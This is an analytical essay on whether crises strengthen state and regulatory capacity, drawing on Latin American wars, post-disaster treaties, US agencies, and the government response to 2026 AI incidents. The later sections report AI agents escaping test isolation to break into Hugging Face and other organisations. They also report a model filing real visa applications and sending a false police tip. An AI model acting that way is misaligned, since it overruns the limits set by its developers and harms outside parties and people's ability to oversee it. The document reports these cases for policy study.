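Latin American countries fought many wars in the nineteenth century, but most did not develop strong tax systems. *Blood and Debt* (Centeno 1997) studied 11 of these countries. In the decades after independence, the armed forces and debt often took more than 80 percent of the budget in Argentina, Brazil and Mexico. Yet Brazil and Chile, which had the best records, never raised even half as much revenue per person as Britain. At least two-thirds of their revenue came from customs duties, compared with about a third in Britain.

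The gap in revenue per person partly reflects Britain's greater wealth. Dependence on customs is better evidence of weak capacity, because a government can collect duties at a few ports, while an income tax requires officials and records across the country.

Centeno concluded that war can build a state only under three conditions:

- The government has no easier source of money than its own population.
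- It already has officials who can manage a sudden rise in revenue and spending.
- It controls its territory and has the support of powerful groups who are willing to be taxed.

He argued that war brings "chaos and defeat" unless some political organisation already exists. He later added, in *The Peaceful Century*, that Latin American states were too weak to fight many international wars, and that the rarity of such wars kept them weak.

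Didac Queralt later studied Centeno's first condition in *War, International Finance, and Fiscal Capacity in the Long Run*. The paper uses data on wars around the world since 1816 and finds that paying for war with taxes strengthened a state's ability to tax. Foreign loans could have the same effect if the government repaid them from taxes, but not if it defaulted and the lenders cancelled the debt or accepted something else instead.

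*Foreign Loans and State Weakening*, Queralt's Broadstreet summary of his 2022 book, describes more than 700 loans issued in London between 1858 and 1914. Many borrowers pledged public assets, such as state-owned firms, as security, and after a default the lenders took over the assets until they had recovered their money. The government then had less income and needed another loan. Japan avoided this trap, which Queralt attributes to its strong domestic credit markets. A ruler who owed money at home had good reason to repay it, because domestic lenders could refuse further loans or even back a rival.

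Unstable governments with weak tax systems were also the most likely to choose foreign loans. A ruler who expected to lose power soon could leave the debt to a successor. It is therefore hard to tell how much of a country's later weakness the loans caused and how much was there already, although Queralt supports his argument with statistical tests and case studies.

A regulator can borrow expertise in much the same way. If it gets through an emergency with engineers on loan from the companies it oversees, it may do well at the time but end up with no more experts of its own than it had before.

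### Winning and losing

The political scientist Luis Schenoni argues in *Beyond Colonialism* (2025) that Latin America's wars strengthened the states that won and weakened those that lost. He disputes the view that the wars didn't build states because it rests on averages that hide this difference. The defeated countries fell behind the winners in railways and revenue per person for more than two decades, although both groups had been developing along similar lines before the wars. He estimates that if Paraguay had not been defeated in 1870, it would have had over 250 more miles of railway twenty years later and collected three times as much revenue.

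Schenoni argues that victory legitimizes the people and policies behind a war effort, while defeat discredits them. But defeat also does direct damage. Paraguay lost territory and a large part of its population, which would have reduced its revenue whatever people thought of their leaders.

He also doubts that foreign money paid for these wars, since half the governments fighting them were in default or under naval blockade. He found that international disputes brought in no extra loans or customs revenue. Instead, currencies lost about 20 percent of their value, which shifted the cost to the population. Coups and civil wars were about twice as likely during international wars, according to Broadstreet's *How War Made the State*.

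This conflicts with Queralt's account, at least for Latin America. They may disagree partly because Schenoni's test covers threats and clashes short of war, while Queralt studied how governments paid for actual wars. The question remains unsettled, and Goenaga, Sabate and Teorell (2018) observed that the few existing studies of war and state-building between 1816 and 1913 reached opposite conclusions.

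Research on war generally suggests that a state's condition before a crisis matters a great deal. A government can expand tax offices that already work, but without them it has to look for money elsewhere. Starting with a strong state isn't enough, though. By Schenoni's account, Paraguay and Peru arguably had stronger states than their neighbours in the mid-nineteenth century, and they then lost their wars.

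### When shocks have led to international agreements

People who hope that an AI warning shot would lead to a treaty often cite the Chernobyl accident. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and within five months governments had adopted two conventions, one on notifying other countries of a nuclear accident and the other on helping them respond. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already existed, counted the Soviet Union as a member, and had staff who knew about both reactors and treaties. Fallout had spread across Europe, and nobody could seriously doubt where it came from.

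The agreement to protect the ozone layer took much longer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer. The chemical industry resisted regulation for a decade. Scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol two years later. By then the UN Environment Programme had prepared a framework for negotiations, and the chemical company DuPont supported controls because it expected to profit from substitutes.

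The Three Mile Island accident led to no treaty. It harmed no other country, and the United States could correct the failings in its own rules. COVID-19 harmed every country, and the World Health Organization could run the negotiations. But governments took until December 2021 to decide to draft a pandemic agreement and until May 2025 to adopt it. The United States stayed out, and the negotiators postponed the terms for sharing samples of dangerous viruses. Disputes over the origin of the virus and rivalry between the United States and China made agreement harder.

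These cases suggest five conditions that make an international agreement more likely:

- A competent international body already exists.
- The cause is clear.
- The harm crosses borders.
- The main governments' interests coincide.
- A workable remedy is ready.

Chernobyl met all five, and the ozone case came close. Three Mile Island met few of them, and COVID-19 mainly lacked a clear cause and political agreement.

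This is a sensible checklist but weak evidence. Five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways, and four famous cases are too few to show which conditions matter. If the successes met nearly every condition, any one condition might have been unnecessary. The scoring also takes judgement, and someone who knows that a treaty followed will tend to conclude that governments' interests coincided. Even the ozone case is open to dispute, because governments signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had established that CFCs caused the hole over Antarctica.

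The Fukushima accident received the same maximum severity rating as Chernobyl, its cause was clear, and the IAEA was still in place, but governments agreed only on a non-binding action plan. One reason may be that the treaties adopted after Chernobyl already covered part of the problem.

A treaty by itself also does little to strengthen a national regulator. The notification convention requires a government to report an accident, but it doesn't supply the engineers needed to prevent one.

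### Five conditions for national regulators

Research on wars and treaties, along with the histories of individual agencies, suggests that five conditions influence whether a crisis builds or damages a regulator's capacity, though none is decisive alone.

#### Who people blame, and for what

The FDA gained powers after the Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths in 1937, which the public could blame on a drug company, and again in 1962, when the public could thank an FDA reviewer for keeping thalidomide off the market. During the COVID-19 pandemic, by contrast, many Americans blamed health officials for the harm caused by restrictions, and at least 26 states weakened public health powers.

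Japan replaced its nuclear regulator with a stronger one after the old regulator took much of the blame for Fukushima. FEMA recovered after failing in Hurricane Andrew in 1992. After it failed again in Hurricane Katrina, Congress passed a law that returned preparedness work to the agency.

The difference may be what the public thought the agency did wrong. Critics accused Japan's nuclear regulator and FEMA of doing too little, for which the natural remedy was a more capable agency, but they mostly accused the health officials of doing too much, which led naturally to limiting their powers. A regulator therefore faces a different political risk when it stops a product that turns out to be safe than when it lets a dangerous one through.

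#### Whether a proposal and a competent agency already exist

The 1938 drug law is the best example of preparation helping a government build capacity from a crisis. Congress already had a bill, and the FDA had inspectors who knew where the old law fell short. Centeno found a similar pattern in wars, which built capacity only in states that already had officials able to use the money.

But preparation doesn't guarantee a good outcome. In 2019 the Global Health Security Index, which compares countries' readiness for epidemics, ranked the United States first. The country also had detailed pandemic plans and one of the world's most respected public health agencies, yet its health officials lost powers. A proposal prepared in advance may also not fit the disaster, as with the drug amendments of 1962. A competent agency can help legislators write a usable law and start using it quickly, but its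 competence gives it limited protection in a partisan dispute.

#### Whether party leaders agree

Agreement between parties helps build capacity. In Besley and Persson's model, a party is more willing to build a powerful agency if it doesn't fear how its opponents will use it. Congress passed the 1962 drug amendments unanimously, and they are still the basis of American drug regulation. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau came from a law that only a handful of Republicans supported, and Republicans have tried to weaken the bureau ever since.

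Parties can also agree on a bad decision. The Senate approved the Department of Homeland Security by 90 votes to 9, and the merger led to FEMA losing its preparedness work. In Japan, by contrast, the opposition improved the government's plan for a nuclear regulator by insisting on an independent commission. Agreement among party leaders may also be a temporary effect of the shock, since opposition leaders often hold back criticism in the first weeks. Agreement probably does more to help an agency survive than to ensure that it is well designed.

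#### Whether the shock damages the government's own machinery

Damage to a government's own staff is especially serious because the government needs skilled people to recruit and train more. An oil spill does no harm to the offices that regulate drilling. In an epidemic, however, the officials who would rebuild the health departments are already working nights and receiving threats. Defeat in war did even greater damage to the Paraguayan state.

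A breakdown inside government sometimes leads to improvement, but whether it does probably depends on how much of the government still works. The US Digital Service, for example, grew out of the failure of HealthCare.gov, but only one website had failed, and the rest of the government could still hire and pay people.

#### Whether another shock follows before recovery

Repeated shocks can wear an agency down even if it would recover from each one alone. Suppose that each shock removes a share $k$ of an agency's experience, that a shock comes every $n$ years, and that the agency makes up a tenth of the remaining shortfall each year. In the long run, the share of its normal experience that it has when the next shock begins is

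$$c = \frac{1 - 0.9^n}{1 - (1-k)\,0.9^n}$$

If each shock removes 20 percent of the agency's experience, the agency enters each one with 90 percent of its normal level when shocks come ten years apart, but only 54 percent when they come two years apart.

A series of shocks can also leave an agency better prepared. After an outbreak of the respiratory disease MERS killed 38 people in South Korea in 2015, the country changed its laws so that health officials could approve tests and trace contacts faster. Those changes helped it respond quickly to COVID-19 five years later. In the nuclear industry, American utilities founded an inspection body after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and it became the model for an international one after the Chernobyl accident in 1986.

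In these examples, several years passed between shocks, which left time to make changes. Shocks closer together can still increase an agency's powers and budget, as in Coyne and Hall's account of nuclear weapons, but they leave less time to train people.

### The cases side by side

The table below compares the agency in each of ten cases before the shock and about five years after it began. The entries are judgements based on the evidence in earlier sections, and "unclear" covers both mixed results and missing evidence.

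| Shock and agency | Legal authority | Expertise | Resources | Legitimacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elixir Sulfanilamide, 1937: FDA | Rise | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Thalidomide, 1962: FDA | Rise | Unclear | Unclear | Rise |
| Three Mile Island, 1979: Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Rise | Unclear | Rise | Fall |
| Hurricane Andrew, 1992: FEMA | Unclear | Rise | Unclear | Rise |
| September 11 attacks, 2001: FBI | Rise | Unclear | Rise | Unclear |
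| September 11 attacks, 2001: FEMA | Fall | Fall | Unclear | Fall |
| Financial crash, 2008: Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | Rise | Rise | Rise | Unclear |
| Deepwater Horizon, 2010: offshore drilling regulator | Unclear | Unclear | Rise | Unclear |
| Fukushima, 2011: Japan's nuclear regulator | Rise | Rise | Rise | Unclear |
| COVID-19, 2020: US state and local health agencies | Fall | Unclear | Unclear | Fall |

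Legal authority rose in six of the ten cases and fell in two. This fits the common view that crises expand government, but authority is the easiest component to observe because new powers appear in statutes. The change in expertise is unclear in six cases, mostly because nobody measured what staff knew before and after the crisis. The table is therefore poor evidence on whether crises often add powers without adding skill.

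The table can't show how often crises build capacity. Nine of the ten cases are American, and it leaves out disasters that changed little, like the 2013 fertiliser explosion in Texas. It also has no comparison with similar agencies that had no crisis, and some of the changes had other causes. FEMA's legitimacy, for example, fell after Hurricane Katrina, four years after the September 11 attacks.

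Still, the cases show that neither the type of crisis nor blame alone determines the result. The same attacks strengthened one agency and weakened another, and Japan's nuclear regulator gained in at least three components of capacity after a disaster for which people blamed its predecessor.

Legitimacy clearly rose in only two cases, and in both, people could see officials doing their jobs well. Frances Kelsey had refused to approve a dangerous drug, and after Hurricane Andrew a reformed FEMA got money to disaster victims faster. Schenoni's winning states similarly gained legitimacy from success. Kelsey could succeed during the crisis because she already had the legal power and knowledge she needed, while FEMA succeeded only after failing and spending years rebuilding.

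## What governments did after the AI incidents of 2026

The public learned of the AI incidents of 2026 mostly from the companies involved, so no official earned the kind of credit that Frances Kelsey won for keeping thalidomide off the US market. By early December, five months after the most serious incident, the US Congress had passed none of the many bills its members had proposed to regulate AI models. The American agency that tests AI models had no permanent director. Several changes that looked like responses to the incidents had begun before them, so it is hard to tell how much difference they made.

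### The incidents

Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents built by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. An agent is an AI system that carries out a long task by itself. OpenAI had been testing its agents' hacking skills and had meant to keep them isolated. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

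On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In early September, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and wrote that AI could "kill us all in a decade", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*

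Although Coxon's warning harmed nobody, it may have moved Congress more than the breach did. Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* describes a surge of proposals in the days after he resigned, and quotes a policy adviser who thought most politicians had never heard directly from a researcher. The effects of the two events are hard to separate because many lawmakers who spoke up in September also cited the breach.

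### What had begun before July

A fair test of the incidents' effect has to exclude what governments were already doing. The table lists the main steps governments took, by date, and shows when work on each began.

| Date in 2026 | Step | When work began | Legal effect by early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| About April | Two White House officials start to co-manage the US testing centre | Before the breach | None |
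| 4 June | Draft Great American AI Act | Before the breach | None |
| 25 June | House committee approves a bill to put the testing centre into law | Before the breach | None |
| 23 July | FRONTIER Act | Before the breach | None |
| 23 July | AI Kill Switch Act | Unclear | None |
| 2 August | EU enforcement powers over AI models | Before the breach | In force |
| 29 September | White House accord with AI companies | After the breach | Voluntary |
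| 4 October | Super Intelligence Force | After the breach | Advisory |
| Early December | Congressional leaders agree to add chip export controls to the defence bill | Before the breach | Awaiting a vote |

The most important early step was the draft Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released on 4 June. It would have authorised $100 million a year over three years for the Commerce Department's testing centre, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Two days earlier, the White House had issued an executive order asking developers for early access to their models. Members of Congress were therefore discussing a tenfold increase in the centre's budget more than a month before the breach.

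The draft also contained most of the rules that people later presented as answers to the breach. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) lists safety plans, independent audits every six months and penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. These would have applied to frontier developers (companies that build the most capable models) with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

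At the state level, Illinois legislators had drafted SB 315, a bill on frontier developers, before July, and California and New York had passed frontier safety laws in 2025.

### Legal authority

#### Bills in Congress

On 23 July Obernolte, Trahan and other members of the House introduced the FRONTIER Act, which includes the safety rules from their June draft. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the bill's duties vary with the size of the developer and include incident reports and independent audits. According to WLRN, the bill would also create an under secretary of commerce for AI security, who could license the auditors, and would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if there were an "imminent catastrophic risk".

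The power to suspend development would be the bill's largest addition to state authority. FedScoop and Broadband Breakfast do not mention it in their accounts of the June draft, so the sponsors may have added it after the breach. But they introduced the bill only three days after OpenAI traced the attack, so they must have written most of it earlier.

The commerce secretary might not have been able to use that power in July. The June draft defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model would help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. If the FRONTIER Act keeps a similar threshold, the secretary would have had to argue that a break-in at one company showed an imminent danger on that scale. The duty to report incidents would have been more useful, because officials would not have had to wait for the companies to disclose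 them publicly.

The clearest attempt to learn from the breach came a month later, when Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted a committee to take up the bill in September and add rules on containment (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). The committee did not act that quickly, and in mid-September Obernolte was still hoping for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December.

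The AI Kill Switch Act, from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, also dates from 23 July. According to WLRN, the bill would require developers to keep a working way to shut down their systems. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*, says it would authorise the government to shut down or restrict risky models. A duty to install a switch would make models safer, but it would add to state capacity only if officials had the authority to order a company to use it.

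Some of the September proposals predated the incidents. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, asked for a vote on their 2025 bill, which would create a federal programme to evaluate AI systems. Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, was reworking a bill from 2023. This fits Kingdon's account of policy windows, in which advocates attach proposals they already have to a new problem.

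#### Why no bill passed

Solender (2026) observes in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that crises are among the few occasions when the two parties in Congress still cooperate. The article points to the infrastructure, semiconductor and gun safety laws that passed with votes from both parties after the pandemic and the January 2021 attack on the Capitol. Those laws came ten to nineteen months after the attack, so five months without an AI law does not show that Congress will fail to pass one.

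The congressional calendar helped opponents of quick action. House Speaker Mike Johnson said on 13 September that Congress should not rush AI legislation, and the House soon left for a recess that lasted until after the November elections. Birkland's point about delay applies here because opponents did not have to win an argument over any bill's content.

The division of work among congressional committees was another obstacle. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the June draft, as a single bill, would have gone to as many as eight House committees. Obernolte and Trahan split it so that each part could go to the committee responsible for its subject. The Science Committee approved its share, but by mid-September none of those bills had reached the House floor. Saxena dates the committee's votes to July, but reporting at the time put the vote on the testing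 centre on 25 June, so that vote could not have been a response to the breach.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in the elections on 3 November. From January they will be able to pass a bill in the House on their own. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so they will also need at least four Republican senators. Overriding a veto by President Trump would take two-thirds of each chamber, so even if every Democrat voted in favour, supporters would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

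The victory may also have reduced the Democrats' interest in compromise. Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act in November and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes. The June draft would have blocked states from regulating how developers build models, while Trahan's new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal law. She also wants audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. If it passed, her version would give the government more authority than the original, but it will be harder to pass without a Republican co-author.

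The present bills will expire when the new Congress meets in January, and their sponsors will have to introduce them again.

#### The dispute over a committee

Democrats also disagree about who in Congress should handle AI. In September Lieu and another Democrat discussed a select committee on AI with Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker of the House in January. Jeffries had not ruled it out by October. Lau and colleagues report that by November some incoming committee chairs were lobbying against the idea because it would take work away from their own committees. In the Senate, Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as their leader on 1 December over Chris Van Hollen, who had backed a joint committee of both chambers. Schumer has not given his view.

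A single committee could hire specialists and spare a broad bill from going through eight others. But House select committees often have no power to send bills to the floor, so a new one could hold hearings without making a law more likely. The creation of the Department of Homeland Security also shows that a reorganisation can damage work that was going well.

Some members of Congress have set up an informal AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which has more than two dozen members from both parties. When an AI system fails, they plan to ask their contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies what happened and advise Congress on how to respond. That might be quick, but some of the caucus's expertise would come from the companies whose failures it was examining.

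#### A law that moved faster

Congress can act quickly on AI when it has a bill ready and a larger one to attach it to. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that by early December, House and Senate leaders had agreed to attach three measures on AI chips and chip-making equipment to the annual defence bill, and that the last committee chairman whose consent they needed had approved. The measures would restrict sales to China and require a way to track advanced chips sent abroad. Congress had not yet passed the defence bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

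The immediate push for the three measures came from a November scandal over Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, and alleged Chinese espionage. The push had little to do with the breach at Hugging Face. Lawmakers had worked on the measures for months, and a year earlier Nvidia's lobbyists had got a related proposal removed from the defence bill. The scandal weakened Nvidia, the main opponent, when a bill that Congress had to pass was nearly finished. Supporters of rules for AI models also had proposals ready, but in September they had no such bill to attach them to, and the president opposed them.

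The chip measures would give the Commerce Department more authority over exports, but they would not let anyone inspect an AI model or stop an unsafe test at an American laboratory.

#### The states

California adopted further AI laws in September 2026. Its legislators normally have to introduce bills by February and pass them by the end of August, so work on most of these laws probably began well before the July breach, though legislators could have responded to it with late amendments. The state's 2025 frontier safety law already required large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

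States may gain more authority next year than Washington does. Democrats won six more governorships in November, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more state governments. But a federal law could displace state laws. Trahan's office told Saxena that the original FRONTIER Act would turn the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois into federal matters. If Congress then underfunded the federal agency, the country could end up with less oversight than the states had provided.

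#### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump met the heads of leading AI companies at the White House, where they agreed to a voluntary accord on internal safety controls, outside audits and regular talks on safety standards. Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing", and his administration has not explained how it will check whether they comply, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*.

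Self-regulation worked in the nuclear industry after Three Mile Island partly because a government agency could shut down a plant. No American agency has comparable power over AI models, and the major questions doctrine would make it hard for an agency to claim such power under an older statute.

The accord could still be useful if it makes companies build the records and audit teams that a later law would require. It could also weaken the case for that law, since opponents could argue that companies already keep records and run audits.

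#### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force on 4 October, as CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026) reports. "Super intelligence" is his preferred term for AI, and on the day of the accord he had ordered federal agencies to use it. The force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and recommend what the federal government should do. The report is due on 1 February 2027 if the 120 days run from the announcement, but it could be due later if they run from when Trump formally established the force.

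Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. He is a lawyer who ran the Securities and Exchange Commission from 2017 to 2020, so he knows how a regulator works, but he has no background in AI research. He told the *Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high" (quoted in Financial Express, *Who is Jay Clayton?*).

The force cannot give orders to developers, but it could add to the government's legal authority, mainly by recommending new laws. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, its charter proposes examining whether the law should require AI laboratories to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get round their safeguards. A recommendation from Trump's own advisers could win over Republicans who would reject the same idea from Democrats.

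Trahan objects that Congress has not authorised the force, so this president or the next could abolish it at will. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute, told the Associated Press that the choice of leaders frames AI safety as a national security matter, which favours secrecy and neglects privacy and consumer protection. FEMA's loss of its preparedness work after September 11 is a precedent for his concern. However, the intelligence agencies have long experience with cyberattacks, and Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On AI* reports that they have sought a larger role in evaluating models.

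### Expertise and resources

The US government's main source of expertise on AI models is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a small unit of the Commerce Department. It began as the AI Safety Institute under President Biden and has changed its name twice under Trump. It tests models by agreement with their developers.

#### The budget

CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of what its British counterpart gets. Congress has discussed much larger sums, but mostly before the breach. The June draft proposed $100 million a year. Three weeks later, the House Science Committee unanimously approved a bill with $20 million a year (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). Obernolte called that insufficient and offered an amendment to restore the $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody knew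 how much the centre needed. He also withdrew an amendment to lift a cap on the number of technical experts the centre could hire.

Even a higher figure in that bill would not have guaranteed the centre more money, because an authorisation only sets out what Congress may spend, and Congress must then provide the money in a separate appropriation. The breach should have strengthened the case for a larger appropriation, and by August OpenAI itself was asking policymakers to give the centre more money and support. In November, the Associated Press still put the centre's budget at $10 million.

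OpenAI's request may serve its own interests, because a respected government test could reassure an AI company's customers, much as FDA approval reassures doctors. Industry support could help CAISSI survive. But a company that likes a voluntary testing centre may not want it to have the power to stop a release.

#### The staff

CAISSI's leadership was already unstable before July. The administration hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute has since been acting director while keeping his own job. Other staff have also left, but the Associated Press does not say how many or connect their departures with the incidents, so the departures are not evidence that the crisis drove experts away.

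It is also unclear whether the crisis caused the centre's move towards the White House. On 12 October Reuters relayed a report by the news site The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. According to the Reuters story, carried by CNA, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited two White House officials six months earlier, or about April, to help manage the centre. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI's staff had recently been told to report informally to a White House office.

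Supporters argue that the move could give CAISSI more prominence and perhaps more money. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring CAISSI's leaders closer to the people who make decisions on AI. The argument is reasonable, since presidential support helped James Lee Witt rebuild FEMA and an obscure unit in a large department is easily ignored.

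Critics worry that officials could alter or suppress the centre's findings to please the AI industry. The move could also take scarce skills away from testing. Three senior people are a serious loss for an organisation with $10 million a year, unless they keep working on the same problems. It is too early to know whether the White House will use the closer link to bring in career professionals, as Witt did at FEMA.

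#### The halt in publishing

Members of Congress began asking in August why CAISSI had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform. The centre may still be testing them. According to the CNA story, it is part of the administration's process for testing frontier models before release, and it might be passing its results to officials privately.

Secrecy makes the centre's expertise much less useful. Outside researchers can't find mistakes in a test they haven't seen, and other governments can't build on it. Congress also has little basis for deciding whether $10 million is enough if it doesn't know what the centre produces.

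#### A harder task

Testing AI agents takes more work than testing a chatbot's answers. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books a flight. An older test would check only whether it made the right booking. An examiner now has to review every step the agent took to learn whether it did something dangerous.

CAISSI's capacity relative to its task probably fell in 2026, even if its budget and staff stayed the same, because the new method of checking the full record of each test run takes longer than the old method of checking only the final answer. To use invented numbers, if checking an answer takes one minute and checking a record takes an hour, a thousand test runs would need about 17 hours of an examiner's time under the old method and 1,000 hours, or roughly half a year of full-time work, under the new one, though software can do part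 of the reading.

Companies can fill some of the gap by hiring independent evaluators, as the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have proposed. But the companies can limit what those evaluators see and can dismiss them. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group, asks what role that leaves for government testing. If the government relies on private evaluators for long, it may never build enough expertise of its own. *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026), a Federal News Network commentary, argues that the government has to start rebuilding its expertise now.

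### Legitimacy

Most Americans supported AI regulation before the incidents. In a Gallup survey in spring 2025, 80 percent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if the rules slowed development. Support that high had little room to rise, so the 2026 incidents were more likely to change how much people cared about regulation than whether they supported it.

The November elections suggest that many voters did care about AI. In an NBC exit poll, more than half said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. But the question combined the two subjects, so someone angry about a data centre's effect on local electricity bills could have given the same answer as someone who feared uncontrolled AI agents. The president's party also usually loses seats in midterm elections, so the poll can't show how many of the Democrats' gains were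 due to AI.

An election can preserve the political effect of a shock after the public has lost interest. Support for leaders often fades within months of a crisis, but the representatives elected in November will serve for two years and the senators for six. Many of these legislators have promised to investigate AI companies. Even a group of business leaders, the Leadership Now Project, has called for mandatory incident reports and a government power to halt the release of models that pose catastrophic risks.

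On 14 September Trump called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax". He has not been consistently dismissive, since he had earlier said he favoured kill switches and he hosted the safety accord two weeks after the remark. But his supporters could reasonably conclude that politicians who demand strict controls are political opponents. American views of health officials split along party lines in 2020 after similar signals from the president.

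The partisan split is incomplete so far. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, called the warnings "scary stuff" on television, but also shared posts questioning whether Coxon had coordinated with groups that fund liberal causes. Coxon said the decision to leave was his own. The head of a group that supports Trump's AI agenda described calls for regulation as political activism. Republicans and Democrats were still writing bills together at the time, and the new House caucus has leaders from both parties.

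The 2026 polls don't measure whether people would accept orders from an AI regulator, because the United States doesn't have one that gives orders to developers. Most complaints that year were that the government had done too little. If a new American agency suspended a popular model and the danger turned out to be small, people would complain that it had done too much, and the 2026 polls would be a poor guide to how much support it kept.

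### Britain, the European Union and Australia

Other governments had different strengths when the incidents began. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests models much as CAISSI does and has a budget of roughly $80 million a year. The British government set up its predecessor in 2023, before any serious AI accident, with an initial £100 million. Britain therefore built more expertise without a shock than the United States had built after one. But UK AISI has no statutory power to make developers submit a model, so it depends on their consent. The government said in 2024 that it would seek to legislate for the most powerful models.

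The European Union has the strongest legal powers of the three. Its AI Act became law in 2024 and since August 2025 has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess serious risks and report serious incidents. On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce those duties. It can demand documents, test a model and order the developer to restrict or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

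Those powers took effect three weeks after the Hugging Face breach, on a date legislators had set two years earlier. They spare the Commission one obstacle that American officials face after an incident, which is having to wait for a new statute. But the Commission may still lack the engineers to judge a frontier model, and it may be unwilling to risk a dispute with Washington by ordering an American company to withdraw one.

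Australia opened an inquiry into a breach of Medicare, its public health insurance scheme. An inquiry can establish what went wrong before legislators write a law, whereas the US Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act without waiting for such findings. But an inquiry gives no agency new powers, so it will add to state capacity only if the government acts on the findings, and by then the public may have lost interest.

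### What five months can settle

The incidents drew attention to AI and revived old proposals. They also gave Trump a reason to negotiate with the companies, although he chose voluntary commitments and a task force under his own control. In Higgs's terms, the United States reached the stage at which people call on the government to act, but the government has barely begun to expand. There is no ratchet effect to measure yet, because Congress has given regulators no new powers over AI models that could outlast the emergency.

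CAISSI's troubles began before the breach, which counts against treating them as evidence that crises drain expertise. About three months earlier, the administration had fired one director and brought in White House managers. A hostile or inattentive government can weaken an agency without any crisis, and the evidence shows only that the incidents did not quickly reverse CAISSI's decline.

The 2027 budget will provide better evidence. If Congress gives CAISSI $20 million, that will be weak evidence that the incidents mattered, because the House committee had approved that figure in June. A grant of $100 million would be stronger evidence, though that figure was also in the draft before the breach. A permanent director and new published reports would suggest that the centre was recovering its expertise, but appointing a director would be easier than producing the reports.

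Whether American regulators gain new legal authority will become clear after the Super Intelligence Force reports and the new Congress takes up the FRONTIER Act. If Clayton's group recommends compulsory incident reports and Republicans support them, the July breach will have helped create a modest but lasting power. If Democrats pass their own version in the House and it fails in the Senate, regulators could face the next incident with the powers they had in June 2026.

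## What a larger AI shock would do to oversight

In the five months after the Hugging Face breach, Congress passed no law on AI models. Many people in AI safety expect a larger shock to succeed where that one has not. Their argument that a disaster would strengthen oversight depends on five premises:

- People notice the harm.
- They attribute it to AI.
- They conclude that AI needs better oversight.
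- The government has the means to provide it.
- The government acts before AI changes too much for the remedy to work.

As an illustration, if each of the five premises had an 80 percent chance of holding given that the earlier ones held, all five would hold about 33 percent of the time. The consequences depend on which premise fails. Oversight stays as it was if nobody notices the harm, but it could get worse if people draw the wrong lesson.

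### Noticing the harm

Although a disaster that closed hospitals would be hard to miss, AI agents have already done things outside their developers' systems that went unnoticed for months. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) gives two examples from Anthropic. The company had told a model to practise on a copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications, in May and August. In July a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic discovered this in late September and told the police in early October.

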